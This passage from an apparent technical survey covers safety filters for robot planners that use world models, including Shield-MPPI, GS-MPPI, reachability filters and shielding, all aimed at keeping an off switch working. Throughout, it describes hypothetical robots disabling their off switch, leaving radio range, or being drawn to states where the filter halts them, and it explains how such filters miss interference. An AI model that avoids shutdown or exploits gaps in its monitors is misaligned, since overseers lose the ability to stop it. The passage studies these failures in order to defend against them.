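Ranking plans by how much they violate a constraint works well for distances, because a plan that enters a hazard by 2 cm is a better starting point than one that enters it by 20 cm. It doesn't help with a switch that either works or doesn't. If every plan in a batch disables the switch, they all violate the constraint equally, and a planner that breaks ties by task score will choose the one with the highest score. Counting the steps on which the switch doesn't work is hardly better, since it favours plans that disable the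 switch late. To use ranking for an oversight constraint, a designer needs a measure of how close a plan comes to breaking it, which barrier functions also need.

Latyshev and colleagues point out that constrained CEM ignores errors in its world model and in its predicted rewards and safety costs. Their method, SPOWL, also trains a cautious policy that acts without planning. A candidate plan qualifies only if its predicted reward and cost are both at least as good as the averages for the plans this policy proposes. If no candidate qualifies, the planner uses the policy's proposals. A final comparison determines whether the robot carries out the planned action or the policy's.

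Reported violations were near zero on a range of simulated control tasks. For an off switch, though, the moving threshold would compare each plan with the cautious policy, so what it permits would depend on how that policy treats the switch. The comparisons also rely on learned estimates of reward and cost, so the planner can still choose a plan whose danger the networks underestimate.

### Correcting the action after planning: Shield-MPPI

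A safety filter can catch an unsafe action after the planner has chosen it. Yin and colleagues built such a filter into MPPI in 2023. Their method, Shield-MPPI, applies the barrier condition twice.

During sampling, each simulated step adds a penalty in proportion to the amount by which it misses the condition:

penalty = *C* × max{(1 − *α*) *h*(now) − *h*(next), 0}

The constant *C* sets the penalty for a violation. After MPPI has averaged its samples, a repair step adjusts the first few actions of the result in small steps, moving them in the direction that most reduces the model's remaining predicted violation.

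The barrier condition would keep the robot in the safe set if every repaired action satisfied it. But the controller has to act many times a second, so the repair stops after a fixed number of steps whether or not it has succeeded. Yin and colleagues call the repair an effective heuristic. Their method also uses a finite penalty, but neither the penalty nor the repair enforces a hard constraint.

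It still worked far better than ordinary MPPI. They simulated a race car one-fifth of full size, with random disturbances and a deliberately poor scoring function. Each MPPI planner in the comparison used 10,000 samples:

| | Crash rate | Collisions per lap | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPPI | 0.46 | 1.02 | 4.90 m/s |
| MPPI with perfect predictions | 0.31 | 0.74 | 4.94 m/s |
| Shield-MPPI | 0.02 | 0.13 | 5.04 m/s |

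The middle row shows a hypothetical planner whose car always ends up where the model predicted. That car still crashed two-thirds as often as ordinary MPPI's, so most of MPPI's crashes probably came from the poor scoring function rather than the disturbances. This is encouraging for oversight constraints, because shutdown avoidance is also a problem with the score, which better predictions alone would not fix.

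Yin and colleagues also drove a real car on a track with bumps that the model did not include. Shield-MPPI averaged 4.61 m/s with 20 samples, compared with 4.30 m/s for ordinary MPPI with 10,000 samples, and they saw no collisions.

The barrier in these tests depended only on the car's distance from the centre line, not on its speed. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) notes that barrier functions combined with MPPI are typically simple distance functions, which do not certify that the system can be kept inside the safe set.

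A filter that acts only after planning can also conflict with the planner. If the delivery robot's planner does not account for the filter, it still forecasts 39 points for the route over the disable button. The robot walks to the button, the filter stops it there, and the next plan again includes pressing the button. Shield-MPPI reduces this problem by including the barrier penalty in its scores, but a valuable enough parcel could outweigh that penalty and bring the robot back to the button.

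### Putting the filter inside the simulation: GS-MPPI

Rabiee and Hoagg's guaranteed-safe MPPI, or GS-MPPI, removes this mismatch. When the planner simulates an action *v*, the simulation first passes it through the safety filter and then predicts the result of the filtered action:

next state = *F*(state, filter(state, *v*))

The planner can sample any action, but the simulation replaces each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one, so every sampled plan describes what the robot would do with the filter running. This removes the need to discard samples that violate the constraint or to tune a penalty for violations.

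The filter has to be fast, because a batch of 1,000 plans with 20 steps each requires 20,000 corrections. Rabiee and Hoagg replace the usual optimisation with a formula. Leaving out a term that is negligible at their settings, it is

filtered action = *v* + *g* × shortfall/‖*g*‖²

where *g* describes how the action affects the rate of change of *h*, and the shortfall is the amount by which *v* misses the barrier condition, or zero if *v* meets it. In the radio example, a robot 80 m from the transmitter may move outward at 2 m/s if *h* can fall by at most a tenth of its value per second. If the planner proposes 5 m/s, the shortfall is 3 and the formula returns 2 m/s.

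The formula handles only one barrier function, so they combine several into one with a soft minimum:

*h* = −(1/*ρ*) log(e^(−*ρh*₁) + e^(−*ρh*₂) + …)

The combined value is always slightly below the smallest of the separate values, so if it is non-negative, they all are. Constraints on position need an extra step, because the robot's controls change its speed first and its position only later. The test combined nine constraints, covering six obstacles, a wall and two speed limits. The same method could combine several oversight conditions, such as radio range and distance from a disable button, provided each has a suitable barrier function.

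In the 2024 simulations, the robot reached four goals without violating a constraint. This shows that the method can work, but not how often it fails. The simulated robot obeyed the same equations that the planner used, with no disturbances and no learned model. The proof also covers only continuous time, whereas the planner simulates in steps of a tenth of a second. Newer work, such as *Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026), continues to build barrier functions into the sampling.

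If the delivery robot's planner simulated the filter, a plan that heads for the button would end with the robot stopped short of it and the switch still working. The forecast of 39 points would disappear, so the planner would have no reason to approach the button. But it would still choose the most rewarding plan the filter permits, which could be the 13-step detour around the operator's tile if the filter allows it. Simulating the filter would therefore prevent wasted attempts to break the rule, but it would also make the search for permitted ways around the rule more efficient.

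### A learned barrier in a learned world model

The methods so far mostly assume that the designers know the robot's dynamics. Younger tested a planner that has to enforce a learned constraint inside a learned world model, the combination that matters most for shutdown avoidance.

A simulated robot moves around a small arena and collects reward by reaching a goal, which then moves elsewhere. In the easier task, PointGoal1, the robot must avoid eight circular hazards. PointGoal2 has ten hazards and ten vases that the robot must not touch. An episode ends at the first violation or after 1,000 steps.

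Younger trained the world model only on existing recordings, 2,022 for the easier task and 3,442 for the harder one. A separate network used the latent to predict the distance to the nearest hazard or vase. The barrier function *h* was this distance minus a safety margin of up to half a metre, and the barrier condition let *h* fall by at most 5% per step.

Three planners used the same model and barrier. MPPI and CEM drew 65,536 plans per round and ranked violators last. The third combined a small MPPI search, with 512 plans per round, with a method called successive convexification:

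1. Take the better of the plan from the small search and the previous plan shifted forward.
2. Near that plan, approximate the world model, the reward and the barrier condition by straight-line functions.
3. Solve the simplified problem, which is convex and therefore has no inferior local solutions to get stuck in. Discourage large changes, because the approximation is accurate only near the original plan.
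4. Simulate the new plan in the full world model and keep it if the improvement is at least a quarter of what the approximation predicted.
5. Repeat up to 40 times.

CEM and MPPI can only test plans they have already sampled, whereas the convex planner uses the slope of the barrier function to compute how to change a plan that violates the constraint.

This made little difference to safety. The main comparison used 240 matched episodes per planner, with margins of at least 10 cm. The convex planner had a violation in 21% of episodes, and MPPI and CEM each had one in 25%. The convex planner's rate was 3.8 percentage points lower than MPPI's, but the 95% interval ran from 9.0 points lower to 1.5 points higher, so the experiment does not establish that either method is safer. Across all six world models that Younger trained for 10-step plans, the differences were close to zero. The convex planner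 earned more reward with plans of 20 and 30 steps.

The convex planner violated the constraint in 58% of episodes when the small MPPI search did not provide its starting plan. It improves a plan locally, so it may never find a good plan if it starts from a bad one.

Taking 128 times as many samples on PointGoal1 did not lower the violation rate either. MPPI's rate rose from 23% to 24%, and CEM's rose from 18% to 26%. A shortage of samples therefore does not explain most of the failures.

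### Warnings that the planner did not act on

The learned barrier was a good indicator of danger. With margins of at least 10 cm, when a plan met the barrier condition, a violation followed within ten steps about one time in 2,000, compared with about one in 30 when the plan failed it. For each planner, between 93% and 98% of violations came shortly after a plan that the model had marked as unsafe.

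When a planner found no safe plan, the robot carried out the least bad one, because Younger did not give it a fallback such as stopping. The convex planner had only 12 violations without a warning in 720 episodes, or 1.7%, so a perfect fallback could have prevented most violations. The robot would have used it often, though, because most warnings did not lead to a violation within ten steps.

The effect of the safety margin supports this explanation. On PointGoal1, increasing the margin from zero to half a metre cut the convex planner's violation rate from 57% to 7%, but also reduced reward considerably. On the more crowded PointGoal2, the rate fell from 37% to 13% with margins of 10 or 20 cm, but rose to 43% at half a metre. A wide margin around every object left so little permitted space that the planner often found no acceptable plan. A stricter constraint can therefore make a robot less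 safe if the planner executes its best available plan when none satisfies the constraint.

With an oversight constraint, this failure could mean that the world model correctly predicts that a plan disables the off switch, the check flags the plan, and the robot carries it out anyway because every other sample also failed. The constraint is hard only if the program refuses to execute any plan that breaks it. Designers should therefore find out what the code does when no sampled plan passes the check before they put much effort into a more accurate barrier.

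The high warning rate is unlikely to carry over to an off switch, however. Every observation in Younger's data included distance readings, which were used to compute the barrier's training targets, and most of the PointGoal2 recordings contained a violation. Few robots will come with thousands of recordings of disabled switches, or with a sensor that measures how close a switch is to being disabled. A violation also ended the episode and cut off all later reward, so the planner had little to gain from dangerous plans that the barrier network had missed. It would have more to gain from such plans if they disabled an off switch.

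If CEM finds no safe plan, either none exists or it has drawn too few samples, and the result does not show which. The convex planner, by contrast, allows plans to break the barrier condition but penalises them for it. If it converges to a solution that still incurs this penalty, there is probably no safe plan close to the current one. On PointGoal2, this happened on 0% of steps with no margin and 26% with a half-metre margin, where violations also rose. A robot could use this signal to stop searching and call its operator.

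The signal doesn't rule out a very different safe plan, such as a route on the other side of the building. It is also reliable only if, as Younger notes, the penalty for each unit of violation exceeds the resulting improvement in the objective. Otherwise, a valuable enough parcel could lead the planner to settle on an unsafe plan even when a very similar plan is safe, and the program would wrongly report that no safe plan was available.

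## What the planner does when no plan is safe

When every plan a planner samples breaks its constraint, it still has to output an action for the robot. Younger's planners carried out the least bad plan, and most of their violations followed such a choice. Control engineers try to prevent these violations by restricting the planner to actions that leave it with a safe plan at the next step, and by preparing a backup policy, such as braking, for when it has none.

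### Keeping a safe plan available

An MPC planner has recursive feasibility if having an acceptable plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step, and therefore at every later step.

Without this property, a planner with a short horizon can react too late. The robot that must stay within 100 m of its transmitter needs 25 m to stop from 10 m/s if it brakes at 2 m/s², so it has to start braking at 75 m. If its planner simulates only two seconds ahead, continuing at 10 m/s looks acceptable until the robot is 80 m out, because two more seconds take it no farther than 100 m. By then it will overshoot the limit by 5 m even if it brakes immediately.

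The standard remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal set, a set of safe states in which the system can remain indefinitely. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains why this works. After the robot carries out the first action, the planner can form an acceptable new plan by keeping the rest of the old one and adding an action that stays in the terminal set. The argument requires fixed constraints and an exact model, since the old plan is useful only if the robot ends up where the model predicted. *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026) extends the guarantee to model errors of limited size by assuming a terminal set that tolerates them. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, prove that a suitable cost term can replace the terminal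 set for some starting states.

The simplest terminal set consists of states in which the robot is standing still. It is safe but makes the robot slow, since the robot can never exceed 4 m/s if every two-second plan must end at rest.

*Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on a simulated robot arm that reached for targets close to a ball and the ground. With no terminal constraint and plans of 15 steps, or 75 milliseconds, almost 70% of 400 runs ended in a collision or at a joint limit. Requiring the arm to be at rest at the end of each plan prevented every failure, but the arm's motion always scored at least 30% worse on the planner's objective than the best possible motion. With plans of 45 steps and a larger, learned safe set, the methods tested scored 15% to 18% worse, and the most reliable of them failed in under 2% of runs when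 the safety margin was large enough.

The learned set did not fully meet the definition of a terminal set. The solver found no way to stay inside it from about 0.9% of 100,000 states sampled near its edge. Shrinking the set does not necessarily help, because the smaller set may also contain states from which the arm cannot stay inside it. Lunardi and colleagues therefore added a way to abort. When no new plan passes, the arm follows its last acceptable plan to a state in the learned set while the program computes a stopping motion, which the arm then follows. This requires only that the arm can stop safely from every state in the set.

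Ending a plan with the robot at rest may not be enough to keep its off switch working. Suppose a robot steps into a lift that is about to descend to a basement without radio reception. A stop command still works as the doors close, so a short plan that ends then, with the robot at rest, passes the check. But the robot can no longer avoid losing contact. The terminal set should therefore contain only states in which a stop command will keep working while the robot waits.

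### When failure is already unavoidable

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a method for identifying the states from which a system can still avoid failure. The designers choose a margin *l*(*x*) that is negative in failed states, such as the distance to an obstacle. The method then finds a function *V* that satisfies

*V*(*x*) = min{*l*(*x*), max over actions of *V*(next)}

*V*(*x*) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from *x* onwards. (This *V* is unrelated to the estimate of future reward in a planner's score.) The maximum selects the safest action, and the minimum takes the margin at the worst moment. If *V*(*x*) is negative, the system will fail whatever it does.

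In the lift example, let *l* be 1 where a stop command works and −1 where it does not:

- In the basement, *V* = −1.
- In the closed lift, *V* = min{1, −1} = −1, because the only next state is the basement.
- In the hall, *V* = min{1, max{1, −1}} = 1, because the robot can stay there.

A filter that checks *V* stops the robot from boarding the lift, while the switch still works. A barrier function built from the same yes-or-no label would reject only the step from the lift to the basement, when the robot already has no alternative. But reachability gives no such early warning about a disable button, because a robot standing next to the button can always walk away, so *V* remains 1 until it presses the button.

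Exact calculation is practical only for systems described by a few numbers. For larger ones, engineers train a network to approximate *V*, usually with a discount factor *γ* that makes the training converge:

*V*(*x*) = (1 − *γ*) *l*(*x*) + *γ* min{*l*(*x*), max over actions of *V*(next)}

Because of the discount, a positive *V* doesn't guarantee that the robot can avoid failure. If an unavoidable failure is *k* steps away and *l* is 1 until then, *V* = 1 − 2*γ*^*k*. At *γ* = 0.99, this is negative only when the failure is at most 68 steps away. A robot that is certain to lose contact in 100 steps gets a value of 0.27, which looks safe. Engineers often intervene at a threshold slightly above zero, which gives earlier warning but still misses failures that are far enough away.

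### The latent safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, applied this method to failures that people can recognise in an image but can't easily write as a formula. They built the filter in four steps:

1. Train a world model on recordings of the robot, including some failures.
2. Label the images as failed or not, and train a classifier on the latents to serve as *l*.
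3. Train *V*, together with a backup policy that tries to maximise it, entirely on simulated experience inside the world model.
4. In use, predict the latent that the proposed action leads to. If its *V* is above the threshold, allow the action. Otherwise, use the backup policy.

The first experiment used a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The learned *V* classified states from images almost as accurately as a version that received the car's true position (F1 scores of 0.984 and 0.987, where 1 is perfect). The learned backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 states in which a perfect controller could avoid it. When the training recordings contained no right turns, the filter classified a state as hopeless if only a right turn could save the car.

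A simulated arm then had to lift a block from between two others. It was allowed to touch and tilt the neighbouring blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, *V* turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced violations from 36% to 20%, and every run without a violation completed the task. A comparison filter that estimated the risk of a violation reduced violations to 22%, but only at a setting that left 70% of runs unfinished.

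The last test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data included 1,300 recordings, of which 150 were demonstrations with a spill. A controller that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a better controller. It also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags but the world model mispredicted how they would move.

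This is good evidence that a learned *V* can anticipate failures that are hard to specify. But the remaining failure rates would be far too high for an off switch, and there is no formal guarantee because the world model, the classifier and *V* could each be wrong. The original filter also needs a new *V* for every new constraint. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) trained a version that can be given a new constraint while the robot is running, as an image of the forbidden outcome. Designers could use it to forbid a newly discovered way of disabling the switch, provided the result is visible in an image.

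### Checking the backup before each action

Model predictive shielding avoids having to learn *V*. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, simulates the backup policy before accepting each action:

1. Predict the state that the proposed action leads to.
2. From there, simulate the backup policy for up to *N* steps.
3. If it reaches a state where the robot can safely remain, without breaking the constraint on the way, carry out the proposed action.
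4. Otherwise, carry out the backup policy's action now.

If the backup works from the robot's starting state, it works from every state the robot reaches. The program accepts an action only if the test in step 3 shows that the backup will also work from the next state. If the program rejects the action, the backup still works from the current state, because the program checked this before the robot took the previous action. So the robot always has something safe to do, even when the planner finds no safe plan.

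For the robot in radio range, the backup is to brake. Suppose it makes one decision per second at 10 m/s. At 65 m it may continue, because it could still brake from 75 m and stop at 100 m. At 70 m, another second at full speed would lead to a stop at 105 m, so the program rejects that option and the robot brakes, stopping at 95 m. This check keeps the robot in range regardless of the planner's horizon.

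The check covers only the current state and one proposed action, so it takes much less computation than proving that a controller is safe in every state. But Bastani assumes accurate perception and known, deterministic dynamics. If a world model provides the simulation, its errors can let a backup that doesn't work pass the check.

Braking whenever the test fails can also keep the robot from finishing its task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) lets a planner search for a more rewarding recovery, such as steering around the obstacle. The plain backup must still work from every state along the way, and it takes over if the search fails. Across 13 benchmark tasks, the method needed 76% fewer interventions than ordinary shielding and earned 29% higher returns. This is an improvement for collision avoidance,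 but it has a drawback for an oversight constraint, because the robot would respond to a refused plan by searching for the most rewarding permitted alternative, when the refusal may be a good reason to involve the operator.

### Stopping and waiting for the operator

The natural backup for an oversight constraint is therefore to stop and wait. This suits a delivery robot on a warehouse floor, because somebody can walk over to it once it has stopped, even if it has left radio range or disabled its switch.

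Other systems cannot simply stop. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, so its backup has to include a landing. A software agent may have taken money from one account but not yet paid it into another. *The Law of Stop* notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to "come to a halt in a safe state". It adds that whether an agent has halted safely depends on which part of it the operator stopped and what the system preserved. Interrupting an agent does not undo the effects it has already had on other systems.

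*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback for such cases. The system returns the agent to a saved checkpoint and carries out compensating actions, such as a refund, for what it has already done. This works only if a compensating action exists. A planner could apply the idea behind model predictive shielding by starting a transfer only if the backup could complete or reverse it from every intermediate stage. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also recommends a safe way to resume work in case the interruption proves unwarranted.

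Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested learned backups for language-model agents, which usually respond to danger by refusing to act. In simulated driving, a safety monitor that could only stop the agent had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Their system, ReGuard, learns a monitor and a recovery policy together. When the recovery policy drove the whole way, it reached the goal safely in 77% of runs and failed in 19%, compared with 85% and 13% for a version that had access to the true state. In a shopping task, ReGuard had to bring a basket's total below $50 before checkout by removing at most five items, and it succeeded with seven of eight starting baskets.

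The monitor's weak point was predicting whether its recovery policy would work. In the driving task, it detected only 56% of the actions after which the policy would fail. A system like this can let an agent continue because it wrongly predicts that the recovery policy can rescue the agent later.

### A rule against self-shutdown

Stopping may break another of the designers' rules, such as Soares and colleagues' requirement that the agent not press its own shutdown button. If halting counts as shutdown and this rule is a hard constraint, the planner has to reject the backup plan of stopping as well, which leaves the robot with no permitted action.

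Designers can avoid the conflict by treating a pause as different from a shutdown. A paused robot stays switched on and responsive, and the operator decides whether it resumes. But a robot that often pauses in a busy corridor may annoy its operator into switching it off, which would count as interference under a two-sided limit on the probability of shutdown.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) requires that the agent have no incentive to press its own shutdown button. An automatic halt meets this requirement as long as the planner gains nothing by triggering it. But suppose a locked door makes the delivery impossible and every further step loses a point. If a halt ends these losses, the planner has an incentive to reach a state in which every plan fails the safety check. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that seeks its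 own shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful. It also suggests counting a shutdown state as safe only if shutting down there does no harm, which would exclude shutting down a drone in mid-air.

### A solver that relaxes the constraint

Many MPC programs never report that no plan is safe. They add a slack variable, which measures how far a plan breaks the constraint, and heavily penalize each unit of it, so the solver always returns a plan.

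If the planner penalizes unsafe plans instead of rejecting them, the reward for delivering a valuable enough parcel can outweigh the penalty. A larger penalty can prevent this, but only when a safe plan exists. Otherwise, the robot carries out a plan that breaks the constraint.

In the robot-arm simulations, the version with a relaxed terminal constraint failed more often at short horizons than the three methods that kept a hard constraint and could abort. Even with those three methods, Lunardi and colleagues did not check after each calculation whether the plan met the learned constraint, because requiring this caused many unnecessary aborts. Designers of an oversight constraint would also be tempted to skip this check, particularly since a filter that works on latents can stop the planner too often.

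Relaxing the off-switch constraint can also give the planner an incentive to get stuck. A planner's estimate of reward beyond its horizon is learned from experience. If the robot has earned more reward because the program relaxed the constraint whenever the planner was stuck, the estimate may become higher for situations where the planner gets stuck. No experiment appears to have tested this, but it follows from how such estimates are learned. A backup that always halts the robot would give the planner no experience of earning reward this way.

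### A backup that shares the planner's faults

The backup should still work when the planner is wrong. In the latent safety filter, *V* and the backup policy both come from the world model that predicts the results of proposed actions, so one error can affect the predictions, *V* and the backup. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated arm that had to move a globe past a vase. Because of errors in the world model, the filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. The paper's remedy compares each predicted latent with the one inferred from the next observation, and makes the filter more cautious as the gap grows. This prevented many such failures, but it reacts only to errors that the robot can observe. A wrong belief about the off switch may produce no observable error until somebody uses the switch.

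A second copy of a learned component can have the same design faults as the first, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensors instead. Shared hardware is another risk. Lunardi and colleagues' fastest version uses the same processor for planning and for calculating the stop, so a crash could disable both. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to build shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and have system-level privileges.

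The backup can also fail, but it is far easier to verify than the planner. This is the idea behind the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one and a monitor that switches between them. The simple controller typically just halts the system, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the design because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible. Engineers can measure a robot's stopping distance at every speed and load, and those measurements remain valid after they retrain the planner.

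The reply is convincing for a robot that can brake, but less so for a software agent that needs a different compensating action for each kind of transaction. It also covers only the halt itself, not the decision to halt. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that the safety case is supposed to rest on the monitor and the backup, whatever planner is used, and warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks this separation. If the monitor relies on the world model to recognise interference with the off switch, testing the brakes does not make that judgement more reliable.

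Some triggers for halting need no world model. For example, a robot can halt whenever it stops receiving a regular test signal from its operator's transmitter, as would happen in the basement. However, receiving the signal doesn't mean that the operator is watching.

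## World models that leave out the off switch

A robot can halt before it disables its off switch only if its software detects that it is about to do so. When the planner uses a world model, the safety constraint usually takes the model's latent state as input, so it can use only the information the encoder kept. This is true whether the constraint is a barrier function, an estimated probability or a learned safety value. An encoder that turns a camera image of a warehouse into a few hundred numbers discards most of the image, which may include a switch on the wall.

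### What the encoder has a reason to keep

Many recent world models learn mainly by predicting their own next latent. Write *E* for the encoder, *f* for the dynamics model and *o* for an observation. Training reduces the error

‖*f*(*E*(*o*ₜ), *a*ₜ) − *E*(*o*ₜ₊₁)‖²

The encoder supplies both the input and the target, so training can lower this error by making latents easier to predict. The easiest latent to predict is one that never changes, so engineers add a second term that forces the latents to spread out. That term does not specify what the latents have to describe. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that for some linear systems, both terms can reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable direction, meaning any direction in which a small deviation grows unless a controller corrects it.

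A world model can still encode an unpredictable object in its latent. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that training selects features as a set, favouring the set whose present values carry the most information about its own next values. A traffic light that changes at random is hard to predict, but its colour helps predict whether a cyclist will ride or stop. In their experiments, a random two-valued light became easier to recover from the latent as it determined more of what happened to the two pictures beside it.

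The model could encode an off switch for the same reason, since the switch's condition helps predict whether a stop command will halt the robot. But if the operator sends a stop command on one step in a thousand, the switch's condition doesn't help with predictions on the other 999. *H-JEPA* (2026) points out that a background that is identical in every recording gives the encoder nothing to use, and the same is true of a switch that works in every recording. Even the condition of a switch that is out of order on one step in a thousand carries only about 0.01 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for the color of a light that is red half the time.

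Encoders can also keep what stays still and lose what moves. Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, trained models on videos of a moving dot. When the background stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos, models that predicted latents lost track of the dot, apparently because the background was easy to predict. *H-JEPA* reports a similar failure on recordings of real robots in many different scenes. In the longer runs with no extra training signal, only 0.8% to 1.6% of the variation in the latents occurred within a recording, and the rest was between recordings. A model trained across many warehouses might likewise use its latent to encode floors and lighting, leaving no room for the switch.

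Models trained to reconstruct the whole image from the latent can retain features that latent prediction discards. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, used a visual cue that always determined the reward. A model that predicted latents retained the cue only as it became predictable, while one that reconstructed images retained it throughout. The weakness of reconstruction is that the model has to represent every part of the image. *TaskSense* (2026) describes a substantial loss of performance in such models when the objects that matter take up little of the picture, and an indicator light of 4 by 4 pixels covers only 0.4% of a 64-by-64 image.

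A third training signal, inverse dynamics, has the model predict the robot's actions from the latents. Toso and colleagues prove that in a linear system with varied enough actions, an encoder must keep every direction the robot can reach within the length of the training sequence if the actions are to be recovered perfectly. This might preserve a disable button, provided the robot presses it in the recordings. But it doesn't require the encoder to keep things the robot can't affect, such as whether the operator is at the controls. In an experiment with three dots by Sobal and colleagues, a model trained this way located the dot that the agent moved with an error of 0.035. Its error for a stationary dot was 0.272, no better than chance (0.235).

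### States that share a latent

Write *E*(*x*) for the latent that the encoder produces from what the sensors show in state *x*. The set of all states with the same latent is called a fiber. Let *r*(*z*, *a*) be any filter that accepts or refuses action *a* on the basis of latent *z*. If *x* and *x*′ lie on one fiber, then

*E*(*x*) = *E*(*x*′), so *r*(*E*(*x*), *a*) = *r*(*E*(*x*′), *a*)

The filter therefore treats *x* and *x*′ alike. If the action disables the off switch in *x* and is harmless in *x*′, every such filter either wrongly allows it in *x* or wrongly blocks it in *x*′. A better classifier on the same latent doesn't help, and a stricter threshold only changes which mistake the filter makes.

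Watching the latent over time may not help either. *Latent Safety Filters* gives the example of a cart that balances a pole and must stay within 2 m of the centre of its track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and how fast it changes, but nothing about the cart. In two simulated runs, the pole starts at the same tilt but the cart starts in different places. One cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other leaves at the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. The latents, the actions and the model's prediction errors are identical throughout, so no monitor that uses only those quantities could tell the runs apart.

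The paper calls the resulting loss of safety the fiber defect. Choose a reference state on each fiber. The defect *D* is the largest amount by which the true safety value *h* of any reachable state on that fiber falls below the reference state's value. For a barrier function on latents with steepness *L*, model error *γ* and rate *α*, the guarantee about the real system becomes

*h* ≥ −(*Lγ*/*α* + *D*)

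where *D* is now the worst defect on any fiber. The first term is the familiar margin for model error. If *h* is again 1 where a stop command works and −1 where it does not, a fiber that contains both kinds of state has a defect of 2, measured from a state with a working switch. Even with perfect predictions, a latent that scores 1 then guarantees only that *h* ≥ 1 − 2 = −1, which is true of every state.

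Accurate predictions do not show that the defect is small. The paper reports results for 60 small encoders trained for the cart, half of them with an extra term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent. The term cut the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03, but the latent prediction error was, if anything, slightly larger with it. Designers who compared only prediction error would have had no reason to prefer the encoders trained with the term.

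### A block missing from the planner's latent

Mootz and colleagues tested the problem with camera images and a working planner. The planner, a version of CEM, steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. In each episode a block stands in one of seven cells. The images show the block plainly, but the readings of the ball's position and speed don't reveal it. Each action is five pushes, and it counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The world model was trained on latent prediction and inverse dynamics, and neither objective does much to make it retain information about a block that the ball can't move.

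They built three filters from 3,000 recorded episodes of random actions:

- a classifier on the planner's own latent, with the world model unchanged
- the same classifier on the latent of a world model that also had to predict the safety labels during training
- a classifier on the latent of a separate, smaller encoder, trained on the safety labels alone

Conformal calibration set each filter's threshold so that the filter should accept at most 2% of unsafe actions. The most revealing test used 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same proposed action unsafe in one and safe in the other.

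| | Planner's latent | Safety labels added to training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block only | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Runs stalled by the filter | 61% | 68% | 22% |

In the planner's latent space, the two scenes in a typical pair were about 100,000 times closer together than unrelated scenes. The filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116, so it made exactly one mistake per pair, as the proof requires.

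The last two rows count only the 109 runs in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of these goals, but 37% of all its runs ended in a collision with a wall and 11% in a collision with the block. The filter with a separate encoder reduced these rates to 6% and 1%. The filter on the planner's latent reduced block collisions to 3% even though it failed to detect the block, largely because it stalled the ball in most runs.

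All three filters met the 2% limit, within sampling error, but the limit applies to unsafe actions overall, not to each kind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 unsafe actions involve the block and the rest involve walls. A filter that accepts 15 of the block actions and 3 of the wall actions has accepted 1.8% overall. A robot's records would probably contain far fewer cases of interference with an off switch than collisions. If interference made up 1% of the unsafe actions, a filter could accept every case of it and still satisfy a 2% limit.

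Designers could close the loophole by calibrating only on cases of interference, but that can't restore information missing from the latent. If a latent gives harmless actions the same scores as their harmful counterparts, a threshold that rejects 98% of the harmful actions also rejects 98% of the harmless ones.

Mootz and colleagues also measured how cautious a filter must be with each latent. They divided the latents and actions into small cells and counted the safe actions that shared a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes a single decision per cell must refuse all of these to avoid accepting any recorded unsafe action. They call the share of safe actions affected the overlap, and it was 96% to 97% on the planner's latent and 44% to 46% on the separate encoder's. The real filters refused far fewer safe actions, because they could distinguish cases within a cell and could accept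 2% of the unsafe actions. Computing the overlap requires only labelled recordings, so designers could do it for an off switch before building a filter.

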